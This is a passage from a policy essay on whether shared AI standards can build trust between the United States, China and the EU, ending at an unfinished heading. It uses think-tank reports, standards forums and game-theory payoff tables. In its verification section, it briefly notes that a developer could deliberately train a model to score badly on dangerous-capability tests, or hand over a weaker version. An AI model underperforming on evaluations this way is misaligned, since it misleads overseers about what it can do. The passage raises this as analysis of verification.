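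Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, makes a narrower proposal in CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*. He suggests that experts from several countries develop common benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test tasks, for military and diplomatic uses of AI in national security. States would use them as confidence-building measures.

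John Seaman, a China specialist at the French research institute Ifri, treats rivalry between the EU and China as probably unavoidable in his October 2024 brief, *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*. He wants enough common standards to keep cooperation on AI safety possible and to stop the two sides' technologies from diverging. He recommends that international work go through established bodies such as ISO and IEC, and that the EU and China each make clear how far foreigners may take part in setting their domestic standards.

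The combined case for shared standards rests on five premises: shared terms reduce misunderstanding, shared tests make claims comparable, regular meetings create lasting contacts, published standards make restraint visible, and governments can do all of this with little political risk.

### Shared terms reduce misreading

Two governments can misjudge each other because they use the same word differently. Cihon describes standards as "a language and practice of communication among research labs". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) extends this idea to AI risks, proposing an international classification modelled on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. That scale numbers nuclear accidents by severity, so a foreign government can tell roughly how serious an accident is without knowing how the reactor works. With a similar scale for AI, Beijing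 could tell Washington that an accident with a Chinese model was minor, in terms both had agreed beforehand.

But states may agree on a word and still need it for different purposes, as the EU's refusal to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 showed. China and the United States could have the same difficulty if they had to rank an incident such as a cyberattack by an AI agent. Fort found that even people who want safety standards for the most advanced AI often leave unclear what kind of document they mean.

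Supporters can reply that it helps to know exactly where two definitions differ. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, explained the EU's position on 42001 at a forum in Shanghai in July 2025, according to SESEC's *CEN-CENELEC JTC21 Involved in 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC)* (2025), so his listeners did not have to guess whether the reason was protectionism. This is a fair point, and it makes shared terms useful even where agreement fails. But the benefit is limited to predictability, since a severity scale does not stop a government from reporting a serious accident as a minor one.

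### Shared tests make claims comparable

A government that calls its military AI "reliable" tells a rival very little unless the rival knows how the system was tested. Reynolds gives the example of models that advise on foreign policy, where a common benchmark could show leaders whether a model tends to recommend escalation. Another could check AI in the early-warning systems that detect nuclear attacks, including whether it has safeguards against an accidental launch. Experts in international law could help test whether military systems comply with the laws of war.

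The main difficulty, as Reynolds acknowledges, is that states may conceal systems that perform badly, or stay out altogether to avoid revealing what they have. They also have reason to hide a very good system, since a rival might learn from a high score what to copy or fear. A published score covers only the version that the government chose to test.

He answers that repeated dealings between states can reveal common interests and make agreements easier to enforce. A government that expects to negotiate with the same rival for decades has more to lose by cheating once. This deters cheating only if the rival eventually discovers it, and a false benchmark score could go undetected for years.

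A better reply starts from his observation that states want their own military technology to work. Neither the United States nor China wants its early-warning system to mistake a satellite launch for an attack. Each could run the common tests in secret and fix whatever failed, and both countries would be safer. This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, but it works without either side having to believe what the other says.

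Reynolds also presents benchmarks as a way for the United States to lead, and he links them to the Trump administration's aim of countering Chinese influence in standards bodies. Chinese officials who read this would have reason to doubt that the benchmarks were neutral. He suggests that experts from a range of interested states help design them, which would reduce the problem, provided China was one of those states.

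### Regular meetings create contacts that outlast quarrels

Cihon calls international standards bodies "focal organizations where opposing perspectives can be reconciled". Their rules favour technical arguments, so a delegate who objects to a clause must give reasons that engineers from other countries can examine. Seaman (2025) similarly argues in *中国和欧盟的人工智能技术标准化*, the abridged Chinese version of his brief, that standards work lets China and the EU settle differences on technical rather than political grounds.

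European and Chinese bodies have kept up such contacts for years. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have a framework cooperation agreement with SAC, and *China AI Policies and Standardizations* (SESEC, 2025) lists supporting that agreement as one of SESEC's tasks. Germany and China also have their own standards commission, which held its 12th annual meeting in October 2024 with semiconductors and electric vehicles on the agenda (SESEC, 2024). The EU imposed extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars the same month.

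Some contacts are personal. Hallensleben began his work on AI standards by co-leading an IEC group on AI ethics with Tangli Liu of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). CEN-CENELEC (2025) reported that in Shanghai in 2025 he still called Liu "my colleague".

Politics can still exclude organizations and companies from standards work. Seaman reports that ETSI became only an observer in the work on AI Act standards because non-European companies, such as Huawei and Microsoft, supposedly had too much influence in it. European companies in China may formally help write standards but face many obstacles in practice, especially in strategic fields. Seaman recommends reciprocity, with each side stating its limits openly and the EU pressing for the same access in China that Chinese companies have in Europe.

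Reciprocity would not connect the committees with the people who make foreign policy. In 2021, *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, a brief from the Berlin think tank interface, described European foreign policy makers as "absent from the AI standardization ecosystem". Defenders of the meetings can now point to better attendance, since a Chinese vice-minister and the British foreign ministry both took part in a standards forum in Shanghai in July 2026.

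This premise has the best evidence of the five, because the meetings have continued through trade disputes. It is much less clear whether anyone has used these contacts to calm a crisis.

### A published standard makes restraint visible

Complete openness about advanced AI could be dangerous, because the details of a powerful model might help people misuse it. Cihon therefore favours partial openness. If a laboratory publicly commits to a particular safety standard, outsiders learn something about its practices without seeing its code.

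The best example in Cihon's paper is ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. By 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. A company that pays this much and lets auditors in gives better evidence of its intentions than one that issues a press release. Cihon adds that ISO 14001 "has not solved larger environmental challenges".

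Cihon's own theory also contains the strongest objection. Some standards need no enforcement once they exist, because everybody gains by following them. A phone that can't call other makers' phones is nearly useless, so no manufacturer wants to depart from the common design. Other standards require people to give something up for the benefit of others. A factory saves money if it ignores a pollution standard, whatever its competitors do. Cihon compares this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both parties would be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by cheating.

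When one side shows restraint in AI, its rival usually has an incentive not to. If an American company delays a dangerous model, its Chinese competitor gains by releasing one, and vice versa. Publishing a standard does not change these incentives. Cihon accepts that such standards need outside institutions to enforce them, such as regulators, demanding customers or certifiers. He also expects incentives to comply to weaken the further an activity is from the market, and he doubts that a safety standard for basic research will emerge without a concerted effort by AI researchers. Governments worried about a rival's secret projects care most about this kind of work, which often has no customer to ask for a certificate.

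A published standard still gives whistleblowers, journalists and foreign officials a rule to judge a laboratory's conduct against. But someone first has to see what the laboratory is doing, so many sceptics want verification before they will speak of trust.

### Standards work costs governments little politically

A government can send experts to SC 42 and keep its own laws, without ratifying a treaty, lifting a sanction or approving of its rival's political system. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) describes the American, European and Chinese approaches as sharing objectives but pursuing them in incompatible ways. The paper proposes common technical protocols to complement the laws. It also warns that standards can entrench large companies and exclude small firms and those in poorer countries, so the protocols would have to be open and cheap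 to adopt.

Standards have become more political, however. *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?*, a report from China Kennisnetwerk, a Dutch network of China specialists, calls them "a key site of geopolitical contestation". Seaman agrees that setting standards is inherently political in a field like AI, partly because switching from a widely adopted standard is expensive. A minister who lets a rival's companies write that standard may be giving up a market for many years. Seaman argues that staying away would do more harm, because China could take its proposals to other forums, such as those of its Belt and Road Initiative, where Europe would have less say.

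That answers the objection reasonably well, but it weakens the argument as a whole if joining a committee takes little money or effort. Such an action reveals little about a government's intentions, because a government that planned to cheat could take it too. ISO 14001 certificates are informative partly because they are expensive. Beijing and Washington should conclude less from each other's membership of a committee when it is easy to join.

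In a shorter article, *Using International Standards as an Agile Tool for Governance*, Cihon (2019) calls standards "a first step" towards limits on the competition in AI. States would begin with definitions and measurements, then move on to commitments that they enforce. He cites the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which provided the framework for the much stronger Montreal Protocol. Both were treaties between governments, so the example shows that a weak treaty can lead to a stronger one, but not that an ISO standard can lead to a treaty.

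Cihon acknowledges that standards could also speed up the race between developers, because they make AI easier to deploy and so bring more money into research. He expects enforced safety standards and greater trust among developers to offset this. But he cannot assume that trust, because whether standards produce it is the point in dispute.

### JTC 21 and Chinese standards bodies in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai every summer, is a recent test of these hopes. Its standards forum on 26 July 2025 drew more than 200 people. CESI helped organise it, and the speakers included a Chinese vice-minister, an official from SAC and the president of ISO. Hallensleben described how JTC 21 works and how its standards support the AI Act.

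The forum released guidelines on AI ethics, governance practices and industrial uses. CESI and more than 70 companies also announced an initiative on shared protocols for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The initiative led to Chinese national standards. In 2026 the Chinese authorities approved eight national guidance documents on how agents identify, find and communicate with each other. CESI led the drafting, with Huawei, Tsinghua University and others, according to Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. The documents joined a national programme that had 344 planned AI standards in December 2025, 64 more than six months earlier, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025).

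Hallensleben returned for the next forum on 17 July 2026. This time he also met CESI and SAC/SC 42, the Chinese committee that corresponds to the international SC 42. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reported that they discussed each side's AI rules, how the two approaches might complement each other, and "potential avenues for cooperation" in governance, testing and standardisation methods. The announcement mentions no joint text, timetable or commitment.

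Other participants did put their names to documents. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) lists the following results.

| Result | Main organisations named |
|---|---|
| QiuSuo 2.0, a set of benchmarks for AI models, agents, robots and computing power | CESI, China's National Health Commission, Huawei, Baidu, state-owned companies |
| Guidelines on AI in industrial robots | CESI, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, British Standards Institution (BSI), Russian Academy of Sciences |
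| Agent standards in Chinese and English, and a model for rating companies' use of AI | CESI, Peking University, National Health Commission, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute |
| Reports on agents in online commerce and on their ethics | CESI, Peking University, Alibaba |
| Partnership programme on trustworthy AI | CESI, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, a UN industrial alliance, the German certifier TÜV SÜD, Microsoft China |

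BSI is among the issuers, but JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC are not. A year earlier, BSI had also joined a Chinese initiative on the safety of open-source models, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). BSI is a member of CEN, but its signature does not bind the other members. The robot guidelines are the most politically striking item because British, Chinese and Russian institutions launched them together during Russia's war in Ukraine. They cover factory robots, in which the three countries share a commercial interest.

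The rating model builds on ISO/IEC 42001, so it may spread that standard among Chinese companies. In his speech, Hallensleben proposed a different rating, the AI Solution Quality Index, which would score a system on about 20 indicators instead of passing or failing it. The index could help a buyer in Milan compare a Chinese product with a French one. But he presented it as a tool for procurement and competition, and it would do little to reassure a defence ministry.

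QiuSuo is closer to what would count as trust between states. One of its aims is international mutual recognition of test results, under which one country accepts tests done in another. Participants in a round table at the forum agreed to explore how to achieve this for AI testing. If a European authority accepted a Chinese laboratory's report in place of its own safety test, it would rely on Chinese conduct and suffer if the laboratory had cheated. Neither CEN-CENELEC nor SESEC reports that any authority has agreed to do so. Their accounts show that the two sides met twice, held more detailed talks the second time, and wanted to continue.

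### The American and Chinese companies' standard

American and Chinese companies have gone further than JTC 21 and CESI by producing a common text. On 6 September 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-profit organisation founded in Geneva in 2023, presented a standard setting security requirements for the supply chains of large language models. The companies named were Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu from China, and Microsoft, Google and Meta from the United States. *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft* (Chen and Feng, 2024) reports that the standard covers a model's whole life and deals with risks such as leaked data, suppliers that break the rules and tampering with the model.

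The companies may have played a smaller part in the standard than the headlines suggested. Chen and Feng write that experts from the companies and other institutions "drafted and reviewed" the text, but don't say who did which. The South China Morning Post's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* reported that researchers from Nvidia, Meta and elsewhere wrote one of the academy's two earlier standards, published in April 2024, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Ant, Baidu and Tencent only reviewed it. The newspaper disclosed that its owner, Alibaba, is an affiliate of Ant. An engineer who reviews a draft does not commit their employer, let alone their government, to following it.

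There is little evidence that the academy's standards are in use. In July 2025 it presented another standard, on security tests for single AI agents, at a Geneva event held with a UN research institute (TechNode Global's *WDTA Sets a New Global Benchmark for Single AI Agent Safety Testing* (2025)). TechIntelPro's *WDTA unveils AI STR Series for secure single AI agent testing* reported that pilot certifications were under way in finance and healthcare, with plans to expand in the Asia-Pacific region. BestHub's *What Is the New AI Agent Safety Testing Standard*, which republished a text by Ant Group, also mentions early assessments in those two sectors. These claims come from the organisations behind the standards and concern the newer work on agents. They do not identify a bank, hospital or regulator that has applied the 2024 supply-chain requirements.

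There is also little sign that European standards writers took up the text. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has a chapter on securing the supply chain. The first 140 entries in its reference list include ISO/IEC standards and American, British and Singaporean guidance, but nothing from the academy. This is weak evidence, because companies could use the standard without ETSI citing it.

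GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* called the project a rare collaboration but said it was unlikely to ease tensions between the two governments, which were blocking each other's companies from important technologies. The standard would be evidence of trust between the states only if it affected such decisions, for example if it led an American agency to allow a Chinese model it would otherwise have banned. None of the reports describes such a decision by either government.

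## The case that standards are a contest for advantage

States that would all gain from a common standard may still disagree about which one to adopt, because the choice decides who gains more. People who regard standards as a contest can therefore accept that shared standards are useful and still expect each government to fight for its own preferred standard.

The protocols that let AI agents identify and contact each other are a good example. Chinese authorities approved national documents on these in 2026, and an American government agency is also working on standards for agents. Suppose American companies have built their products around protocol A and Chinese companies around protocol B. If both countries adopt the same protocol, an American customer's agent can order from a Chinese seller's agent, but the companies on one side have to rewrite their software. The table gives invented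 values for each outcome, with the American gain listed first.

| | China adopts A | China adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **United States adopts B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each country would rather accept the other's protocol than have none in common. Once both use the same protocol, whether A or B, neither can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this the *Battle of the Sexes*, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to watch boxing or opera. Both agreements are "Pareto optimal", meaning neither side can do better unless the other does worse, so better engineering cannot settle this kind of dispute.

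Holding out can leave both countries worse off. In the game's third equilibrium, each country insists on its own protocol 60% of the time and gives way otherwise, so they end up with the same protocol only 48% of the time. Each gains 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it could have had by conceding at the start. Each therefore wants to convince the other that it will never concede. One way is to move first, for instance by selling millions of agents that use its protocol before any committee meets.

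The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied this reasoning to international communications in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Other scholars had concentrated on market failure, in which states need better information or institutions to escape a result that is worse for all of them. Krasner argued that states mostly disagreed about which of several efficient agreements to choose, and that their relative power decided the choice. A powerful state can move first, decide who takes part, or tie the choice to something else the weaker state wants.

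Two of his cases show the difference power makes. States never agreed on common rules for remote sensing, the observation of other countries from satellites, because a state with a satellite did not need permission from the countries below. They did agree on rules for radio frequencies, because two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other and no state could solve that problem alone, but the rules changed when the balance of power changed.

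In the agent example, power would change the numbers in the table. Suppose Chinese companies sold so many agents at home and in friendly countries that using B alone was worth 2.5 to China. China would then refuse A, which is worth only 2, and the United States would have to accept B or go without a common protocol.

The table probably overstates the harm of disagreement in software, because programmers can often write a converter between two formats. It also covers only standards that everyone wants to follow once they exist, and a limit on dangerous models would not be one of them.

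### What governments say they want

The Trump administration described standards as a prize in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," it wrote, and will also gain economic and military benefits. *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes the sentence. The administration wants to export standards together with chips, models and software to countries that join an American "AI alliance".

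One passage of the plan is a complaint that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance in international bodies. The bodies it lists include the United Nations, ITU and the G7, but not ISO or IEC. According to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the United States is to use its position in such bodies to "counter authoritarian influence", which requires Americans to stay in them. Michael Depp, one of the CNAS commentators, thought the passage changed the tone of American policy more than its substance.

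Later statements are similar. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, announced an initiative on secure and interoperable standards for AI agents. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) includes it in a strategy to promote American AI exports. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, saw the initiative as a way for the United States to shape agents worldwide through technical bodies that Chinese entities "often dominate" (FDD, 2026). That description does not fit SC 42, which has an American chair and secretariat.

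In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, deepfakes and risks to physical infrastructure, but said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. Nextgov's headline, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), is broader than his words justify. ISO has no authority over states, so scepticism about supranational governance need not extend to it.

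China announced its own plan for global AI governance three days after the American one. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the two, describes the Chinese plan as more narrowly concerned with international governance, standards and norms. The numerical targets are in an earlier document. In June 2024 China's industry ministry and three other state bodies issued MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), with three targets for 2026:

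- more than 50 new national and industry standards
- more than 1,000 companies applying and promoting standards
- participation in writing at least 20 international standards

These targets show that the Chinese state plans its standards work, but they are weak evidence of an attempt to take over international bodies. The third target is for Chinese organisations to take part in writing standards, which companies from any large economy would expect to do. Safety and governance make up one of the seven parts of the planned system, and most of the others concern technologies and industries.

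On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, of the market regulator that oversees SAC, told a press conference that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total has no starting date, so readers cannot tell from it whether China met its 2026 target. It is also several times the number of Chinese-led projects in SC 42, so the rest must come from other committees and organisations, or from a broad definition of leading.

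The domestic figures are just as hard to compare with the targets. An industry ministry official said in August that China had formulated nearly 200 "key" AI standards so far (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026), but this is a running total, whereas the guidelines called for 50 new standards.

The Chinese state does not act as a single player either. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) names the market regulator, the internet regulator and the industry ministry among the agencies that shape AI standards policy. The industry ministry recently set up its own AI standards committee, although the market regulator already had a national committee for the same field. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* describes the ministry's committee as clearly aiming for international influence.

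The European Commission's 2022 standardisation strategy called for "an assertive global role" for the EU. Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, said that Europeans had to become "standard-makers, and not just standard-takers". The strategy does not mention China, but it refers to "other actors" with a much more assertive approach, and Kerry reads it as partly a response to Chinese activity. Yet Kerry notes that representatives of EU countries already held most of the secretariats in ISO and IEC, more than either China or the United States.

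On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. Its executive vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said that "those who set the standards shape the technologies, products and markets of tomorrow". The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It also wants the EU to coordinate its work in international bodies more closely, in line with WTO principles. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) mentions clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests.

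All three governments therefore talk about standards roughly as the contest view predicts. Their statements are good evidence of what they want but weaker evidence of what happens in committees, because a ministry that wants money for standards work has a good reason to call it strategic.

### Who may take part

Each side has also made rules that limit what foreigners can do in its standards work or what its companies may share with them.

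In December 2022 the EU amended its regulation on standards so that only national standards bodies can take the main decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The change mattered most for ETSI, where companies vote directly. Kerry writes that the amendment was plainly aimed at large American and Chinese technology companies and has a "whiff" of protectionism. He also warns that Europe would lose expertise, because its own AI companies lag far behind.

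His criticism applies less well to JTC 21, where foreign companies never had a vote and can still send experts. The direct vote they lost was in ETSI.

The proposal of October 2026 would repeal the amended regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Other standards organisations could then contribute to technical work when a need was urgent or highly specialised. Some foreign companies might regain influence that way, though contributing to a draft is not the same as voting on it. The 2022 rule continues to apply until EU lawmakers agree on a replacement.

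China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, promises foreign-funded companies an equal part in standard-setting, but Seaman found that they face many obstacles in practice. One reason is that the legal procedure gives the ministries that organise the drafting considerable discretion over whom to invite. Kerry notes that some Chinese standards are also compulsory, including those on health, safety and state security. A foreign company may therefore have to obey a standard it had little chance to influence.

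The American restriction came from export controls. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods or technology. Even explaining a design to a Huawei employee in a meeting can count as an export. The government then issued a temporary licence that allowed American companies to work with Huawei on 5G in certain standards bodies.

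Because the licence permitted some standards work, lawyers could conclude that other standards work was forbidden. Kerry reports that this unintended effect deterred Americans from taking part and had little effect on Huawei. Participants also took the licence as a sign that Washington was using standards as a political tool. The Biden administration revised the rules to allow people to share information in standards work more generally, but people Kerry consulted were still unsure in 2024 what they were allowed to do.

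None of these measures excludes a rival from SC 42. They affect Europe's own standards, China's own standards and the conduct of American companies.

### The reply that the threat is overstated

Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jacob Feldgoise argue in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023) that standards bodies are hard to manipulate. They do not claim that the Chinese Communist Party is trustworthy in those bodies.

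Anyone who wants to impose a bad standard has to get it through a committee and then persuade companies to use it. Consensus rules make the first step difficult, especially in ISO, with its slow procedure. If a bad standard passes, companies can usually ignore it, as they have ignored many ITU standards. Chinese participants have reportedly flooded ITU with weak proposals, often because their government pays a subsidy for each one.

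Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for evidence of manipulation in comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, sent to NIST. Only one described an instance of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. American standards professionals told the two researchers privately that Chinese participants usually keep to the rules and that some of their proposals are good. The best-known exception dates from 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings had been ordered to vote for Huawei's proposal.

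China's participation in ISO also seems to have grown without giving it control. China took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, which put it third behind the United Kingdom and Germany. It held 69 secretariats in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth by that measure.

This evidence has limits, some of which Sheehan and Feldgoise point out. Companies with business in China may have been afraid to complain, or worried that a complaint would provoke a clumsy response from Washington. The comments concerned standards in general and became public in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT made AI a much more political subject.

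A state can also gain an advantage without breaking any rule. If the Chinese government pays skilled engineers to write the first draft, the committee's final text will probably suit Chinese companies. Sheehan and Feldgoise accept this, and also mention the royalties that companies earn when a standard requires their patented technology. Their findings therefore rebut the charge of cheating but not Krasner's argument, which is about who gains more from an honest bargain.

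Their point that companies can ignore a bad standard also depends on the technology. Telecommunications companies can hardly abandon a 5G standard that everyone else uses. In AI, a harmonised standard has legal weight in the EU, and WTO rules give governments a reason to build on international standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China could exploit the WTO rules at home by passing its own domestic standard through the ITU and then requiring foreign companies in China to follow the "international" text.

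They worried more that the United States would overreact. Cutting public funding for standards work or banning Chinese participants, they argued, could damage a system that mostly works. Standards experts in America and Europe told them that trying to exclude China would probably destroy the system. They also recommended a wide survey of participants to find out how common manipulation is, and help for small companies and civil society groups. By one estimate, keeping one engineer in standards committees costs a company more than $300,000 a year.

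Later evidence has mostly supported their view of manipulation. Kerry heard similar accounts from companies and standards organisations in 2023. He also cites a US advisory committee on telecommunications, which found no empirical evidence that any government had comprehensively taken over the process. However, these sources overlap, and people who work in standards bodies have an interest in defending them.

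The overreaction has only partly happened. President Trump has ordered officials to withdraw from several global bodies and to cut funding for others, Nextgov reports. But the United States and China both still sit on SC 42's parent committee, and the Action Plan tells Americans to compete within standard-setting bodies. So far Washington has attacked international AI governance much more than it has attacked ISO.

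### Working with partners in open bodies

Kerry proposes a middle course in his report for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. The United States, the EU and similar countries would coordinate with each other first, then take their work to international bodies that stay open to China. His title, *Small Yards, Big Tents*, adapts a phrase from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who wanted export controls to be "a small yard with a high fence". Kerry would limit the government's leading role to a few concrete security needs, such as buying military equipment and government computer systems. Industry and other participants would lead on everything else, as they do now.

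Kerry's model for cooperation between partners was the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021. By May 2023 it had published shared definitions of 65 AI terms and mapped where each side was active in standards. He wanted to extend this work to the G7 and add joint research, comparisons of priorities and a search for gaps in existing standards. He proposed taking the results mainly to ISO and IEC, and asked governments to be more open about what they discussed with each other.

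Even these partners competed. On 5 December 2022, the day the council published a plan to cooperate on AI standards, the Commission issued its draft request for separate European ones. Relations have since become more difficult. According to Nextgov, Helberg said in Brussels in April 2026 that EU rules were pushing American companies away. Geoff Gertz, another CNAS commentator, had warned in 2025 that American trade policy was making allies wonder whether the United States was a trusted partner. Kerry's proposal depends on agreement between the United States and the EU, which has weakened since he wrote.

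A coalition of EU countries and their partners could also look threatening to Beijing. Each country has one vote in SC 42, so the coalition would have many. If its members settled on protocol A before the committee met, Chinese delegates could argue against it but would probably lose. China could respond by organising its own partners through the Belt and Road Initiative or the BRICS group, both of which already appear in its standards strategy. Kerry's demand for openness would help, because Chinese delegates could respond to the coalition's published reasons, but it would not change the number of votes on each side.

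### What rivals learn from bargaining

A contest under shared rules can make a rival more predictable. If Chinese delegates usually follow procedure, as Sheehan and Feldgoise found, their American colleagues can expect them to answer objections and accept the result of a ballot even while pushing for Chinese interests. Published strategies also help, because an American delegate who has read the Chinese guidelines will not be surprised by a proposal on smart manufacturing or read a hidden military purpose into it.

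Agreements like those in the table are also easy to rely on. Neither country gains by abandoning a protocol that both use, so neither needs inspectors to check whether the other has switched.

But bargaining also gives each side reasons to mislead. A government that would settle for 2 has an incentive to act as if it would rather walk away, so what it says in a negotiation is poor evidence of what it will accept. If Krasner is right, the agreement is also only as stable as the balance of power behind it. That balance can shift quickly in AI, and a government cannot be sure its rival will want the same standard in five years.

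Restrictions on taking part add to the mistrust. When American engineers stayed away from meetings with Huawei, they lost a chance to hear what Huawei's engineers wanted and why. Strategies that treat standards as a weapon have a similar effect within meetings, because a delegate who expects manipulation may mistake an ordinary technical objection for a political move.

This kind of predictability is much weaker than trust between states. If nobody gains by breaking an agreement, a government that keeps it shows little about what it would do if it could gain by cheating. Its behaviour after losing a vote would show more. Suppose China voted against a test method in SC 42, lost, and then let its regulators accept results obtained with that method. Other governments would learn that China was willing to follow the rules even at a small disadvantage to itself.

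## The case that trust needs verification

A government that promises to hold back a dangerous model may gain by breaking its promise, unlike one that adopts a shared protocol for AI agents. People who put verification first argue that an agreed text is not enough for such a promise, and that each side needs evidence of the other's conduct that does not depend on the other's word.

Suppose the United States and China each promise that their companies will withhold any model that can help make biological weapons. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with the United States first.

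| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **United States complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China complies, the United States gets 3 by complying and 4 by cheating. If China cheats, the United States gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. The United States therefore gets 1 more by cheating whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. So both cheat and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both complied. Wording the standard more precisely does not change these payoffs.

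Inspection can change these payoffs. Let p be the probability that a state that cheats gets caught, and L the loss it then suffers, for instance through sanctions. Cheating a rival that complies is then worth 4 minus p times L on average, while complying is worth 3, so complying is the better choice only if p times L exceeds 1. If L is 5, p must exceed 0.2. If p is 0.3, cheating is worth only 2.5 on average, even though seven in ten cheating states would not be caught.

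The numbers are illustrative. If secretly finishing a model first brought a military advantage worth 9 instead of 4, a government would cheat even if it was certain to be caught, since 9 minus 5 is still more than 3. False alarms also make cheating harder to deter. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state one time in ten, complying would be worth only 2.5, and p would have to exceed 0.3.

No court can impose the penalty L on a great power. The most likely penalty is that the victim stops complying too, which cuts the cheating state's payoff from 3 to 1 in each later year. At a loss of 2 a year, the penalty would take two and a half years to reach 5, which might not deter a government focused on the short term.

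Even with verification, a government needs to trust its rival. If it complies and the rival cheats, its payoff is still 0, so it has to believe that the rival fears being caught.

### What a standard can supply

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Above a set threshold, developers would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause.

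A treaty like this would need a defined quantity. The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulation at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

Governments would also have to agree on which computation to count, because researchers disagree about whether to include computation after the initial training. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for initial training and another 2 × 10²⁴ to refine the model. The total exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ operations, but the initial training alone does not. A standard could settle in advance which figure applies, so that neither side could later accuse the other of cheating because they had counted differently.

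The limit itself probably belongs in the treaty. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given model needs, and some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, while an ISO project can take three years. The standard could fix the rule for counting compute, which should change slowly, and leave the limit to regular meetings of the treaty's members.

Standards could also supply test methods, record formats and competence rules for auditors. A test method would specify the questions, settings and grading. With a shared record format, developers would log training runs in the same way, so an inspector could compare the log with the chips and electricity a data centre had used. Competence rules would set out what an auditor has to know, as those ISO and IEC published in 2025 do for certifiers of AI management systems.

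Technical standards do not give inspectors access to a data centre. A false log can still follow the agreed format, so inspectors also need evidence the developer does not control, such as chip makers' sales records. Compute is easier to verify this way because it depends on physical equipment from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". If inspectors find a violation, only governments can impose a penalty.

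Tests of a model's behaviour are much harder to rely on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Slightly rewording a question can change a score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Righetti's argument that a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is fairly reassuring, but a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to guide a novice through making a weapon.

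A low score is much less reassuring between rivals, because the developer could have trained its model to answer badly or handed over a weaker version.

The burden of proof also matters. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Other proposals would require developers to produce positive evidence of safety. This requirement would raise p, because a state could treat missing evidence as a breach, but it would also lead to more false accusations.

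### Accepting a rival's certificate

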